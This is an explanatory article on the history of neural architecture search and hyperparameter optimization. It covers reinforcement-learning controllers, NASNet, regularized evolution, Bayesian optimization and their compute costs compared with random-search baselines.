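# Neural architecture search and AutoML as a historical test of automated experiment efficiency

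## What automated search does and how its efficiency is measured

Neural architecture search is a family of methods in which a program, rather than an engineer, chooses the layout of a neural network. The program picks a layout, trains a network with that layout (or evaluates it in a way that takes less computation), records the score and picks again. The 2022 survey *Neural Architecture Search*, by White, Safari and colleagues, traces the idea back to at least the late 1980s. It drew wide attention only after Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published a search based on reinforcement learning in 2016. By the time of the survey, researchers were producing more than a thousand papers on the subject in two years.

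In each of these searches, a program chose a long series of machine-learning experiments, and many of the papers report both the compute used and the result. They therefore bear on a question that people otherwise tend to argue from intuition, which is how much more a fixed amount of compute yielded when machines chose the experiments. The reported totals alone do not settle this, because a search can appear to use little compute, or to find a good network, for reasons unrelated to the program's choices.

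### Training, validation and test

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training run sets the weights by feeding examples through the network, using a formula called the loss to measure how wrong the outputs are, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch, and a run may last hundreds of epochs.

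A network's architecture is the layout of its layers, operations and connections, chosen before training. A hyperparameter is any setting fixed before training, such as the number of layers or the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step). *Hyperparameter Optimization* (Bischl, Binder and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes hyperparameters, which are inputs to the training procedure, from the weights it produces.

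A low loss on the training examples proves little, because a large network can overfit, meaning that it fits the noise in those examples as well as the patterns. Practitioners therefore split their data into three parts, as *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) describes. They train every candidate on the training set, compare the candidates on the validation set, and measure the winner's error on the test set. The test set matters more as the search gets longer, because the best of a thousand validation scores is partly due to luck and so overstates how well the winner performs. Lindauer and Hutter (2019), in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search*, therefore reserve the test set for reporting the final result.

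Hyperparameter optimization is the automated search for good settings, and AutoML (automated machine learning) aims to automate the whole process, from cleaning the data to deploying the model. *What is neural architecture search?* (Li and Talwalkar, 2018) classifies architecture search as a part of hyperparameter optimization, which is itself a part of AutoML. White and colleagues accept the overlap but point out that the techniques often differ. A typical hyperparameter is a number or a choice from a list, and its allowed values do not usually depend on the other settings. An architecture is a graph of connected operations, and changing one part can alter which options are possible in another.

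White and colleagues also give the task in symbols. For a set of architectures *A*, the search tries to solve

$$\min_{a \in A} L_{val}(w^*(a), a) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(a) = \arg\min_w L_{train}(w, a)$$

within some budget of time or compute. The right-hand side is an ordinary training run, which finds the best weights *w\** for one architecture *a*. The left-hand side looks for the architecture whose trained network has the lowest validation loss. Every guess at the outer problem requires a solution to the inner one, and this is where the money goes.

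### The three working parts

An earlier survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018), divided these systems into three components, and most of the field has adopted that division.

The search space is the set of all candidates that the designers allow. It can be enormous even when the rules are simple. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) describes a space for language models with eight nodes in a row. Each node takes its input from one earlier point and applies one of four functions to it. The first node has one possible input, the second has two, and so on, which makes 8! × 4⁸ combinations, or about 2.6 billion. With two nodes, the same rule gives only 2! × 4² = 32 combinations. *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) reports training all 32 ten times each,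 which took around 5,000 GPU-hours. At the same rate, training each of the 2.6 billion once would take a single GPU more than four million years.

Designers usually shrink the problem by searching for a cell, a small building block repeated in a fixed pattern to form the whole network. In the best-known version, for images, the program designs two cells: one that preserves the height and width of its input and one that reduces them. Humans decide how many copies to stack and in what order. Elsken and colleagues list three advantages of searching for cells. The search space is much smaller, designers can adapt a cell found on a small data set to a larger one by stacking more copies or widening them, and repeated blocks had already worked well in networks designed by humans. However, a search over cells cannot discover a better way to arrange them.

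The search strategy is the rule that picks the next candidate. *Automated Architecture Design for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) calls a rule adaptive if its later picks depend on earlier scores, and non-adaptive otherwise. Random choice is non-adaptive. Evolutionary algorithms, which alter candidates that have scored well, and reinforcement-learning searches are adaptive. An adaptive rule has to divide its budget between variations on the best candidate so far and regions of the search space it has never tried. If it stops exploring too early, it can spend the rest of its budget on mediocre candidates.

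The evaluation method is how a search scores each candidate. Training the candidate fully gives the most faithful score but takes the most compute. Methods that use less compute include training for fewer epochs, on less data, on smaller images or with a smaller network, and weight sharing, in which one large network supplies the trained weights for many candidates. In their 2018 article, Li and Talwalkar estimated that partial training takes roughly a tenth of the compute of full training, and that methods specific to architecture search take a hundredth to a thousandth.

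White and colleagues note that strategy and evaluation are not cleanly separate in many weight-sharing systems, because a single process both trains the large network and shifts preference among its parts. The division is still useful as a list of places where a saving might have come from.

### The test beds

Most of the evidence comes from three data sets. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs, with 10,000 of them set aside for testing. ImageNet, in its standard form, has about 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand classes. Each trial on it takes much more computation, so researchers often searched on CIFAR-10 and then used the resulting cell on ImageNet. For both, the usual measure is the error rate, the share of test images that the network puts in the wrong class. Accuracy is 100% minus the error rate.

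Penn Treebank is a collection of English text, mostly newspaper articles, on which a network learns to predict the next word. The network is scored by its perplexity, and a lower score is better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the network gave to the words that actually came next. A network that gave every correct word a probability of 1/56 would have a perplexity of 56, as if it were guessing among 56 equally likely words.

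The leading networks differ little in accuracy. Among the five leading CIFAR-10 networks that Li and Talwalkar tabulated in 2018, one of them designed by hand, test error ranged from 2.13% to 2.98%, a difference of 85 images in a test set of 10,000. The field has also relied on few benchmarks. Lindauer and Hutter observed that CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank still dominated more than 300 papers after Zoph and Le. Methods developed and judged on the same two data sets can overfit to them, much as a network can overfit to its training data.

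### Two ways to save

The cost of a search comes down to one line of arithmetic:

total cost = candidates tried × cost per candidate + cost of retraining the finalists

Compute is usually measured in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day. GPU-days can be compared fairly only between similar chips. Lindauer and Hutter warn that if one method took twice as long as another but ran on an older processor, the processor may explain the whole difference. They also want the total to include every search a method performs, the validation of each search's winner, and any time people spent tuning the search program for a new data set.

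The formula shows two main ways a search can reduce its total compute. It can try fewer candidates before it reaches a given quality, which is sample efficiency, or it can use less compute on each candidate. The following example is invented and assumes that all four searches end with equally good networks.

| Search | Candidates tried | GPU-days per candidate | GPU-days of retraining | Total GPU-days |
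|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random picks, full training | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 1,010 |
| Better picks, full training | 100 | 1 | 10 | 110 |
| Random picks, cheap scores | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 110 |
| Better picks, cheap scores | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 20 |

The two middle rows use the same total compute, so a paper that reported only the total would not show whether the saving came from better picks or from using less compute per score. Better picks mean the program has learned something about which experiments are worth running. If each score takes less compute, the program has learned nothing about that. Somebody has found an experiment that needs less compute, and in all of this history that somebody was a human. A ninefold reduction in compute is useful either way, but only better picks are evidence about how well machines choose experiments.

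In the last row, search compute has fallen a hundredfold, from 1,000 GPU-days to 10, but total compute has fallen only about fiftyfold because retraining takes as much as before. Retraining limits the savings in practice too. In their 2019 paper, Li and Talwalkar break down the compute used by two weight-sharing searches on Penn Treebank. One used 1 GPU-day to search and 1 to retrain its four finalists. The other used a quarter of a GPU-day to search and 1 to retrain.

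### When a cheap score is good enough

The row with random picks and low-compute scores rests on an unstated assumption that the candidates that score best with little compute would also score best with more. A network trained for a tenth of the usual time will nearly always look worse than it would at the end, but Elsken and colleagues explain that this does no harm so long as the order of the candidates stays the same.

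Rank correlation measures how closely a low-compute score's ranking of candidates matches their ranking after full training. The most common version in this field is Kendall's tau. It is the number of candidate pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 when the rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

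Li and Talwalkar's 2019 paper reports enough data to calculate tau by hand. They trained four architectures, each the winner of a search on Penn Treebank, for 3,600 epochs and recorded validation perplexity along the way. After 300 epochs, three of the six possible pairs were in their final order, two were reversed and one was tied, which gives a tau of 1/6, or about 0.17. After 500 epochs, all six pairs were in their final order. After 1,600, one pair was reversed, for a tau of 0.67. Two of the architectures differed by 0.1 in validation perplexity after 300 epochs but by a full point in final test perplexity.

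That test was hard as well as very small, because all four architectures had already won something and so were close in quality and easy to rank in the wrong order. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019), on networks that label each pixel of an image, reports a better result using Spearman's coefficient, a related measure on the same scale. The correlation between results from short and longer training was 0.904 for twenty architectures drawn at random and 0.734 for twenty picked by a trained search program. The gap may well have the same cause, since a program that has learned to pick good candidates leaves fewer obvious failures to sort out. A score that takes little compute can therefore correlate well with final quality across a whole space by identifying the bad architectures, and still be a poor guide to the order of the best ones.

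### Random choice as the measuring stick

When a search program produces an excellent network, the result could be due to the program's choices, a search space in which almost everything is excellent, a generous budget, or the training recipe, meaning everything about how the network is trained apart from its architecture. Lindauer and Hutter regard the recipe as often far more important than the precise architecture. Researchers can isolate the effect of the program's choices by replacing them with random ones while keeping the search space, recipe, evaluation method and total budget the same. Any advantage the program still has over random search is due to its choices. Both methods need several runs, because nearly all search methods involve chance and a single good result may be luck.

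Lindauer and Hutter distinguish random sampling from random search. Random sampling draws one candidate and keeps it. This involves no search, so choosing takes almost no compute, and the expected result is the average quality of candidates in the search space. Random search draws many candidates, scores each and keeps the best.

Random search does much better than random sampling. A single random draw lands in the best 5% of a space one time in twenty. If the scores are reliable, the best of *n* draws lands there with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 95% for 60 draws, regardless of the size of the space. A program that beats random sampling may therefore have only tried several candidates and kept the best, which takes no intelligence. To show that it learned from its results, it has to beat random search using the same amount of compute. Papers do not always use the two names this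 way. The "random search policy" in Yu and colleagues' paper draws one architecture per run, so it is random sampling in the terms used here.

An advantage over random search can be a better score for the same compute or the same score for less compute, and the two can give quite different impressions. If, for example, random search reaches 3.0% error after 100 GPU-days and 2.9% after 400, while an adaptive strategy reaches 2.9% after 100, the advantage can correctly be described as either a tenth of a percentage point or a fourfold saving in compute. Lindauer and Hutter propose plotting the quality of the best candidate so far against the compute spent, so that a reader can take either measurement from the same plot.

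## Reinforcement learning search that trained every candidate

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016), which drew wide attention to the field, trained each candidate network from scratch, recorded one accuracy figure and discarded the trained weights. This method was simple but required a great deal of computation. A string of choices can describe a network's layout, so Zoph and Le built a second neural network, the controller, to generate such strings. A program builds and trains the network that each string describes, and the network's accuracy on validation images becomes the controller's reward. A learning rule then adjusts the controller to make strings like those that received high rewards more likely.

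### How the controller writes an architecture

The controller is a recurrent neural network, which produces a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward from earlier items. For images, it designs networks of convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and record how strongly each patch matches each filter. For each layer, the controller selects a filter height and width (each 1, 3, 5 or 7) and a number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64). It computes a probability for each option, samples one, and feeds the result into its next step, so later choices can depend on earlier ones. It also determines, for each earlier layer, whether to add a skip connection, which passes that layer's output directly to the current layer.

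Three choices with four options each make 64 possible layers. A network of 15 layers therefore has 64¹⁵ possible layouts, or about 10²⁷, before counting skip connections. The controller's weights start as random numbers close to zero, which makes all its options almost equally likely. It is therefore in effect a random search at first, and any improvement over random search has to come from the rewards.

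### How a reward changes the controller

Engineers normally train a neural network by calculating how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss. That calculation is impossible here, because the accuracy comes out of an entire training run and there is no such thing as a tiny change from a filter height of 5 to one of 7. Zoph and Le used REINFORCE, a rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992, which needs only the reward itself. The aim is to maximize the expected reward of the architectures the controller writes:

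$$J(\theta_c) = E_{P(a_{1:T};\,\theta_c)}[R]$$

Here *θ*<sub>c</sub> stands for the controller's weights, *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>T</sub> are the choices that make up one architecture, and *R* is the reward. The rule estimates which change to the weights would raise *J* fastest from a batch of *m* trained architectures:

$$\nabla J \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(R_k - b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla \log P(a_{k,t} \mid a_{k,1},\dots,a_{k,t-1})$$

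The term with the logarithm is the change to the controller's weights that makes choice *t* in architecture *k* more likely, given the choices before it. The bracket multiplies that change by the reward of architecture *k* minus a baseline *b*, which is a moving average of the accuracies of earlier architectures. If the architecture did better than this average, the controller becomes more likely to repeat the choices that produced it, and if it did worse, less likely. The inner sum runs over the choices in one architecture, and the outer sum, divided by *m*, averages over the batch.

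Suppose the controller gives each of the four filter heights a probability of 1/4 and draws 7, and the finished network earns a reward 0.05 above the baseline. The rule then raises the logit for 7, the number from which the controller computes that height's probability, in proportion to 0.75 × 0.05. It lowers the logits for the other three heights, each in proportion to 0.25 × 0.05. If the reward had been 0.05 below the baseline, the rule would have lowered the logit for 7 and raised the other three by the same amounts.

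The baseline is there to reduce noise. Accuracies are always positive, so without it the rule would push up the probability of every choice it happened to draw, including poor ones, and would rely on good choices getting a slightly larger push on average. Subtracting *b* does not bias the estimate, provided that *b* does not depend on the current choice. The probabilities of all the options always add up to 1, so the pushes that a constant reward would produce cancel out on average:

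$$\sum_a P(a)\,\nabla \log P(a) = \sum_a \nabla P(a) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

The formula also explains why this kind of search needs so many candidates. It multiplies every choice in the string by the same number, *R*<sub>k</sub> − *b*. A 15-layer network involves 45 choices about filters and up to 105 about skip connections, and all of them receive the same credit or blame, so a bad choice in a good network becomes more likely along with the rest. The search can distinguish the bad choice from the good ones only by averaging over many networks, each of which takes hours to train.

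### The 2016 experiments

Zoph and Le ran 100 copies of the controller with shared weights. Each copy trained eight networks at once, which occupied 800 GPUs in total. The search on CIFAR-10 trained 12,800 architectures for 50 epochs each. Because so many trained in parallel, each GPU trained only 16 networks on average, one after another. Each network trained on 45,000 images, and the reward was the cube of its best accuracy on 5,000 other images over the last five epochs. Cubing makes differences at high accuracy count for more, so a rise from 90% to 92% lifts the reward from 0.729 to 0.779. The researchers set the schedule for the networks' depth, which started at six layers and increased by two after every 1,600 candidates.

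After the search, the researchers picked the architecture with the best validation accuracy and ran a small grid search over the learning rate and three other training settings, trying combinations from a fixed list. They trained the best model until it stopped improving and only then measured its test error. They also ran three versions of the search with different search spaces, and manually widened the network from the third version. The paper compares the results with DenseNet, a hand-designed family of networks in which layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers.

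| Network | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|---|
| Search, version 1: filters and skip connections | 4.2 | 5.50% |
| Search, version 2: strides as well | 2.5 | 6.01% |
| Search, version 3: two pooling layers at fixed positions | 7.1 | 4.47% |
| Version 3 with 40 more filters in each layer | 37.4 | 3.65% |
| DenseNet, 100 layers, narrow | 7.0 | 4.10% |
| DenseNet, 100 layers, wide | 27.2 | 3.74% |
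| DenseNet-BC, 190 layers | 25.6 | 3.46% |

In the main result, the searched network had a test error of 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for the wide DenseNet, a difference of nine images in the test set of 10,000. It was also 1.05 times as fast. The later DenseNet-BC had a lower error than both, but Zoph and Le argue that the comparison is inexact because DenseNet-BC saves parameters with a technique they did not use.

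The table shows more about where the improvement came from. In version 2, the controller also chose the stride (how many pixels a filter moves at each step), and the result was slightly worse, which the paper attributes to the larger search space. In version 3, the researchers restricted the controller. They allowed two pooling layers, which shrink the image by summarizing neighbouring values, at layers 13 and 24. They had the controller design 13 blocks of three fully connected layers rather than 39 separate layers, and they offered it smaller numbers of filters. Error fell to 4.47%. Adding 40 filters to every layer, a change that did not come from a search, lowered it to 3.65%. Without those extra filters, the searched network had almost exactly as many parameters as the narrow DenseNet and a higher error, 4.47% against 4.10%.

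The search did something new by finding a competitive network in an enormous space, starting from almost uniform choices, but it did not clearly beat the best human design of the same size. Its choices were not arbitrary, since the version 1 network's error rose from 5.50% to 7.97% when the researchers removed all the skip connections, and to 5.56% when they connected every layer to every other.

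The second experiment, on Penn Treebank, gave a stronger result. The controller designed a recurrent cell, the unit a language network uses to combine each new word with its memory of the earlier ones. Each cell was a tree with eight leaves. At each node, the controller chose whether to add or multiply two inputs and which of four functions to apply to the result, which made about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells. It could try 15,000 of them, each trained for 35 epochs, with 400 networks running at a time on CPUs. The reward was a constant divided by the square of the validation perplexity.

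The best network reached a test perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the best previous one. Part of this gap came from size, since the new network had 54 million parameters and the earlier one 24 million. A smaller version with 25 million parameters scored 64.0, so the improvement at roughly equal size was 2.0 rather than 3.6. Both the smaller version and the earlier network used shared embeddings, a technique designed by people in which the network represents words the same way on input and output. Without shared embeddings, the searched cell scored 67.9 with 32 million parameters. Here too, a grid search over the training settings followed the architecture search.

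Zoph and Le then tried the cell on a different task, predicting text one character at a time, and trained the widely used LSTM cell in the same set-up with the same number of parameters. The new cell scored 1.228 bits per character and the LSTM 1.243 (lower is better). This comparison is better controlled than the one with the published record, and the new cell's advantage, though small, counts in its favour.

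### What the 2016 search cost

Published accounts of the cost disagree by a factor of two. White and colleagues give 800 GPUs for two weeks, or 800 × 14 = 11,200 GPU-days. The 2016 paper gives the number of GPUs but no duration, and so do Le's slides for a talk on the work. The duration comes from the follow-up, by Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*. The first version of that paper describes a reduction from four weeks to four days, and a footnote in the final version puts the earlier search at 800 GPUs for 28 days:

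800 GPUs × 28 days = 22,400 GPU-days

The footnote labels the product "GPU-hours", which must be a mistake, since 800 GPUs running for 28 days is 537,600 GPU-hours. Copying the label understates the compute by a factor of 24. The 28-day figure has better support than two weeks because Zoph and Le both worked on the follow-up.

Even this total is probably approximate. If the 28 days covered the one search of 12,800 architectures, each candidate took 1.75 GPU-days, or 42 hours. If they covered all three versions of the CIFAR-10 search, each candidate took less. The total also counts the GPUs as busy throughout, but some may have stood idle while each copy of the controller waited for all eight of its networks before updating. The total excludes the Penn Treebank search, which ran on other hardware.

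### NASNet: search for a cell, then stack it

Zoph and colleagues estimated that a search on ImageNet would take months, so they searched on CIFAR-10 instead. They looked for two cells, one that preserves the size of its input and one that reduces it, and stacked copies of both into a large network for ImageNet. The resulting networks are known as NASNets.

Each cell consists of five blocks. To build a block, the controller picks two earlier outputs, an operation to apply to each, and whether to combine the results by adding or concatenating them. That makes five decisions per block, or 50 across the two cells. White and colleagues put the number of distinct architectures in this space at 10³⁵.

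The researchers compiled the list of 13 possible operations, including several sizes of convolution and pooling, from those common in the literature on image networks. They also decided how many copies of each cell to stack, how many filters to start with, and where that number should double. They trained the controller with proximal policy optimization, a later relative of REINFORCE, because it made training more robust and faster to converge.

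The search trained 20,000 candidates for 20 epochs each, in small networks with only two copies of the size-preserving cell between reductions. The researchers used the 20-epoch scores to shortlist the best 250 candidates, then trained those fully before choosing the winner.

On CIFAR-10, a network built from the winning cell had an error of 3.41% with 3.3 million parameters. The widened network of 2016 had needed 37.4 million to reach 3.65%. The ImageNet networks kept the cell's layout but stacked more copies of it, and all their weights were trained from scratch. The largest network reached 82.3% accuracy in the first version of the paper and 82.7% in the final one. The best hand-designed network in the first version's comparison, DPN-131, reached 81.5% with 32.0 billion multiply-and-add operations per image, compared with 23.2 billion for the 82.3% NASNet. The final version also lists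 SENet, a hand-designed network then unpublished, which matched the 82.7% but used considerably more computation.

The advantage was larger for networks small enough to run on phones. With 564 million operations per image, a NASNet reached 74.0%, while MobileNet, a hand-designed network, reached 70.6% with 569 million. A cell found by searching on CIFAR-10 was therefore useful on ImageNet, in networks of several sizes. This was better evidence of a real discovery than another CIFAR-10 result would have been, because no search had used ImageNet scores. However, the training recipes were not identical. The NASNets had a new form of regularization (a method of discouraging overfitting) that randomly switched off paths inside the cell, increasingly often during training. Zoph and colleagues found that it improved the final results significantly.

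### Where the elevenfold saving came from

The same footnote lists the NASNet search as using 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. The appendix lists 450 GPUs, which would make it 1,800 GPU-days. The following comparison of the two efforts uses the footnote's figures and assumes that the 28 days covered a single search.

| | Zoph and Le, CIFAR-10 | NASNet |
|---|---|---|
| Total GPU-days | 22,400 | 2,000 |
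| Candidates tried | 12,800 | 20,000 |
| GPU-days per candidate | 1.75 | 0.1 |
| Epochs per candidate | 50 | 20 |

Total GPU time fell by a factor of about 11, even though NASNet tried about 50% more candidates. GPU time per candidate fell by a factor of 17.5. On these figures, none of the saving came from needing fewer experiments. Training each candidate for 20 epochs instead of 50 accounts for a factor of 2.5, and the rest came from smaller networks and a move from Nvidia K40 chips to the faster P100. People made all of these changes. Using the two-week figure for the earlier search, GPU time per candidate would have fallen nearly ninefold instead, and the conclusion would be the same.

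The four days may also exclude the full training of the 250 finalists. If each finalist trained for 600 epochs, as the published CIFAR-10 networks did, that added 150,000 epochs, compared with 400,000 in the whole search. The researchers had also run smaller preliminary experiments to settle on the search space.

### The comparisons with random search

Both teams checked whether the controller did better than chance. Zoph and Le ran random search on the Penn Treebank task and compared its results with the controller's after every 400 models. The controller's best model was better, and the averages of its best 5 and best 15 were better by a wide margin. Both methods searched the same space and had trained the same number of models at each comparison. Zoph and Le sized every network to have about the same number of parameters, so the compute was also roughly equal.

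This is evidence that the controller learned something about recurrent cells. But the plot shows only the difference between the two methods, not how good the best random cell was. The published perplexities of 64.0 and 62.4 came after a grid search and, in the second case, with a larger network, while the best cell from random search got neither. The paper reports no random search on CIFAR-10, so its best-known result, 3.65% error, has no control for comparison. Le's slides list two other adaptive searches on CIFAR-10, an evolutionary one at 5.4% error and one based on Q-learning, another form of reinforcement learning, at 6.92%, but their search spaces and budgets differed, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of the search strategy.

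For NASNet, Zoph and colleagues ran the random-search control on CIFAR-10. They searched the same space but made each design choice with equal probabilities instead of the controller's learned ones. They trained every candidate for 20 epochs and compared the two methods at the same number of candidates. The controller's best model was more than one percentage point more accurate than the best random one, and its top models were also better on average. They still describe random search as only slightly worse than reinforcement learning, with a smaller gap than in the 2016 work, and take this as a sign that the search space was constructed well enough for even random candidates to do reasonably well.

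One percentage point is a lot among fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, where the leaders in 2018 were all within 0.85 points of one another. It means less after 20 epochs, when networks still differ in how fast they learn as well as in how good they will become. The controller had been trained to raise exactly this 20-epoch score, so some of its lead may have come from networks that learn fast. The researchers could have checked this by fully training random search's best 250 candidates, as they did with the controller's, and comparing the winners on the test set, but they report no such comparison. Neither paper reports repeating its control with fresh random seeds, so the size of the advantage could be partly due to luck. An equal number of candidates also doesn't guarantee equal compute in this space, because a controller rewarded only for accuracy can end up choosing cells with more weights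 and slower operations.

Reinforcement learning stopped being the standard way to choose candidates. White and colleagues attribute its decline to direct comparisons in which regularized evolution and Bayesian optimization outperformed it.

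## Evolution and Bayesian optimization: choosing the next candidate from past results

A reinforcement-learning controller is a complicated way to use past scores because it adds a second neural network with its own weights and settings. Evolutionary search needs no second network, since it keeps a pool of candidates that have scored well and makes small random changes to them. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to all the scores so far and calculates which untried candidate is most worth testing.

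### Regularized evolution

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, applied evolution to the NASNet search space, so their candidates were pairs of cells like those that Zoph and colleagues' controller had designed. The search starts by training 100 random architectures, which form the population. It then repeats a short cycle:

1. Draw 25 networks from the population at random.
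2. Make the one with the highest validation accuracy the parent.
3. Copy the parent's architecture and make one random change to it, called a mutation.
4. Train the new network, score it and add it to the population.
5. Remove the oldest network in the population, however good it is.

The first two steps form a tournament, and its size controls how strongly the search favours the best networks. In a tournament of one, every network is equally likely to become a parent, whatever its score. With 25 draws from a population of 100, the best network enters each tournament with probability 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%, and wins whenever it enters. It stays in the population for 100 cycles, so it has about 22 children if no better network appears.

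A mutation picks one of the two cells, one of that cell's five blocks and one of the block's two inputs. It then either connects that input to a different earlier output or swaps the operation on it for another from a fixed list. One time in twenty it changes nothing, and the search trains the same architecture again. The search uses past results only to choose parents, not mutations, and Real and colleagues describe the whole method as "random search plus selection".

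Real and colleagues added the last step, removing the oldest network. Evolutionary searches of this kind commonly remove the worst network in the tournament instead, which allows a good one to stay indefinitely. But training is noisy, and a mediocre architecture sometimes scores well by luck. If it stayed for the whole search, it could fill the population with its descendants. Under the age rule, an architecture lasts beyond its 100 cycles only if the search trains it again and it again scores well. Real and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture, which they tested in an artificial search space where noise was the only difficulty. The age rule did better there and in most of their small experiments on greyscale images.

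### Three strategies under the same conditions

The NASNet comparison with random search had two gaps: Zoph and colleagues reported neither repeated runs nor full training of random search's best candidates. Real and colleagues filled both. They ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, using the same code to build, train and score the networks. Each run tried 20,000 candidates for 25 epochs apiece and occupied 450 K40 GPUs for about seven days:

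15 runs × 450 GPUs × 7 days = 47,250 GPU-days

That is about 129 years on a single GPU, not counting the runs used to tune the two adaptive methods. Those runs tried five configurations of evolution and eight learning rates for the controller.

Evolution took the lead early and reached half the maximum accuracy in roughly half the time. Real and colleagues put little weight on that ratio because it depends on the accuracy level chosen. By the end, evolution and reinforcement learning had reached similar accuracy, both ahead of random search. The researchers then enlarged the top 20 candidates from each run and trained them for 600 epochs. The evolved networks had higher test accuracy than those from random search at a similar amount of computation per image, and they matched the accuracy of the reinforcement-learning networks with less computation.

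This is good evidence that adaptive choice beat random choice in the NASNet space, since the advantage held over five runs and after full training. The evidence that evolution beat reinforcement learning is weaker. Real and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement learning controller might have found better networks than evolution did if it had been carefully tuned, though the tuning would have required many more experiments.

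The best evolved architecture, AmoebaNet-A, had a CIFAR-10 test error of 3.34% with 3.2 million parameters, compared with 3.41% for a NASNet with 3.3 million. On ImageNet it reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for a NASNet of about the same size. A larger version drew attention by reaching 83.9%, then a record, but it had 469 million parameters, more than five times as many as the version that scored 82.8%. The researchers had widened it by hand until they ran out of memory.

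### Bayesian optimization

Evolution generally needs thousands of trials to compete with Bayesian optimization, according to *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021), but when each trial takes a lot of computation, researchers can typically run a few hundred at most. Bayesian optimization does more calculation between trials so that it needs fewer of them.

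Bayesian optimization begins with a handful of scored candidates and fits a surrogate model to them. For any untried candidate, the surrogate predicts a score and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar candidates have similar scores, so its predictions become less certain farther from the candidates already tried. An acquisition function then combines the prediction and its uncertainty into one number for each untried candidate. The program trains the candidate with the highest number, adds the result to its data, refits the surrogate and repeats.

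A popular acquisition function is expected improvement. Let *f\** be the lowest validation error so far, and let the surrogate's prediction for candidate *x* be a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. If the trial produces an error *y* below *f\**, it improves on the best result by *f\** − *y*. If not, the improvement is zero. Averaging over the possible values of *y* gives

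$$EI(x) = E[\max(f^* - y,\, 0)] = (f^* - \mu)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\phi(z), \quad z = \frac{f^* - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, which is also the chance that the trial beats *f\**, and φ(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at *z*.

Suppose the best error so far is 5.0% and the program has to choose between two candidates. The numbers are invented.

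| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted error, *μ* | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Standard deviation, *σ* | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| *z* | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| Chance of beating 5.0% | 84% | 37% |
| Expected improvement (percentage points) | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The program trains B, although the surrogate predicts that B will be worse than the current best. A will probably improve the result, but only slightly, while B has a reasonable chance of improving it a lot. If B has an error of 5.6%, the refitted surrogate predicts poor results near B with little uncertainty. Expected improvement there drops almost to zero, so the program trains A next.

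Gaussian processes don't suit every search space. If a network can have two or three layers, for example, a setting for the third layer exists only in three-layer candidates, and it is unclear how similar a candidate with that setting is to one without it. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) can handle such conditional settings, which *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (2023) gives as the source of the word "tree" in the method's name.

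TPE models the settings instead of the scores. It splits past trials into a good group, for example the best 15%, as in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), and a group with all the rest. It then estimates how common each setting is in each group, and prefers candidates that maximize the ratio

$$\frac{l(x)}{g(x)}$$

where *l* is the density of settings in the good group and *g* is the density in the other. Suppose that after 100 trials, 6 of the 15 good ones had three layers (40%), and so did 17 of the other 85 (20%). The ratio for three layers is then 2, and TPE leans towards it. Under TPE's assumptions this ratio puts candidates in the same order as expected improvement does, as *Speeding Up Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization by Task Similarity-Based Meta-Learning* (2022) sets out. The weakness is that the original TPE estimates the density of each setting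 separately, a procedure that *Auto-WEKA* (2012) describes. It can therefore miss a learning rate that works well only in combination with some other setting.

SMAC, another widely used method, predicts scores directly from settings, as a Gaussian process does. Its surrogate is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and easily handles settings whose values are chosen from a list.

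### The 2020 Black-Box Optimization Challenge

Few researchers were using any of these methods. Turner and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading machine-learning conference, reported tuning hyperparameters, but only 7% used anything other than manual tuning, grid search or random search. They organized a competition with the stated goal of showing decisively that Bayesian optimization and similar methods were better. The competition was carefully designed, which matters because its organizers favoured one result.

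In each of 60 final problems, an entry had to tune a standard machine-learning model on one data set. The models, such as random forests, support vector machines and simple neural networks, needed little enough computation to train without a GPU. An entry proposed eight candidates at a time for 16 rounds, or 128 trials. The organizers kept the final problems secret, disguised the names of the hyperparameters, and ran each submission on these problems only after the competition closed. They repeated every search 30 times, and 100 times for the top 20 teams.

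Error rates on the 60 problems are not on the same scale, so the organizers converted them to scores before averaging. On each problem, a score of 0 means the search ended no better than a typical single random draw, and 100 means it found the best known settings every time.

To express the results as sample efficiency, they calculated how many trials random search would have needed to match each entry's score. They pooled 256 random searches of 128 trials each, giving 32,768 trials per problem, and used them to estimate random search's average score after any number of trials up to that total. The winner, a team from Huawei, scored 93.5, which random search would have needed 15,512 trials to match. Dividing by 128 gives the headline figure of 121.

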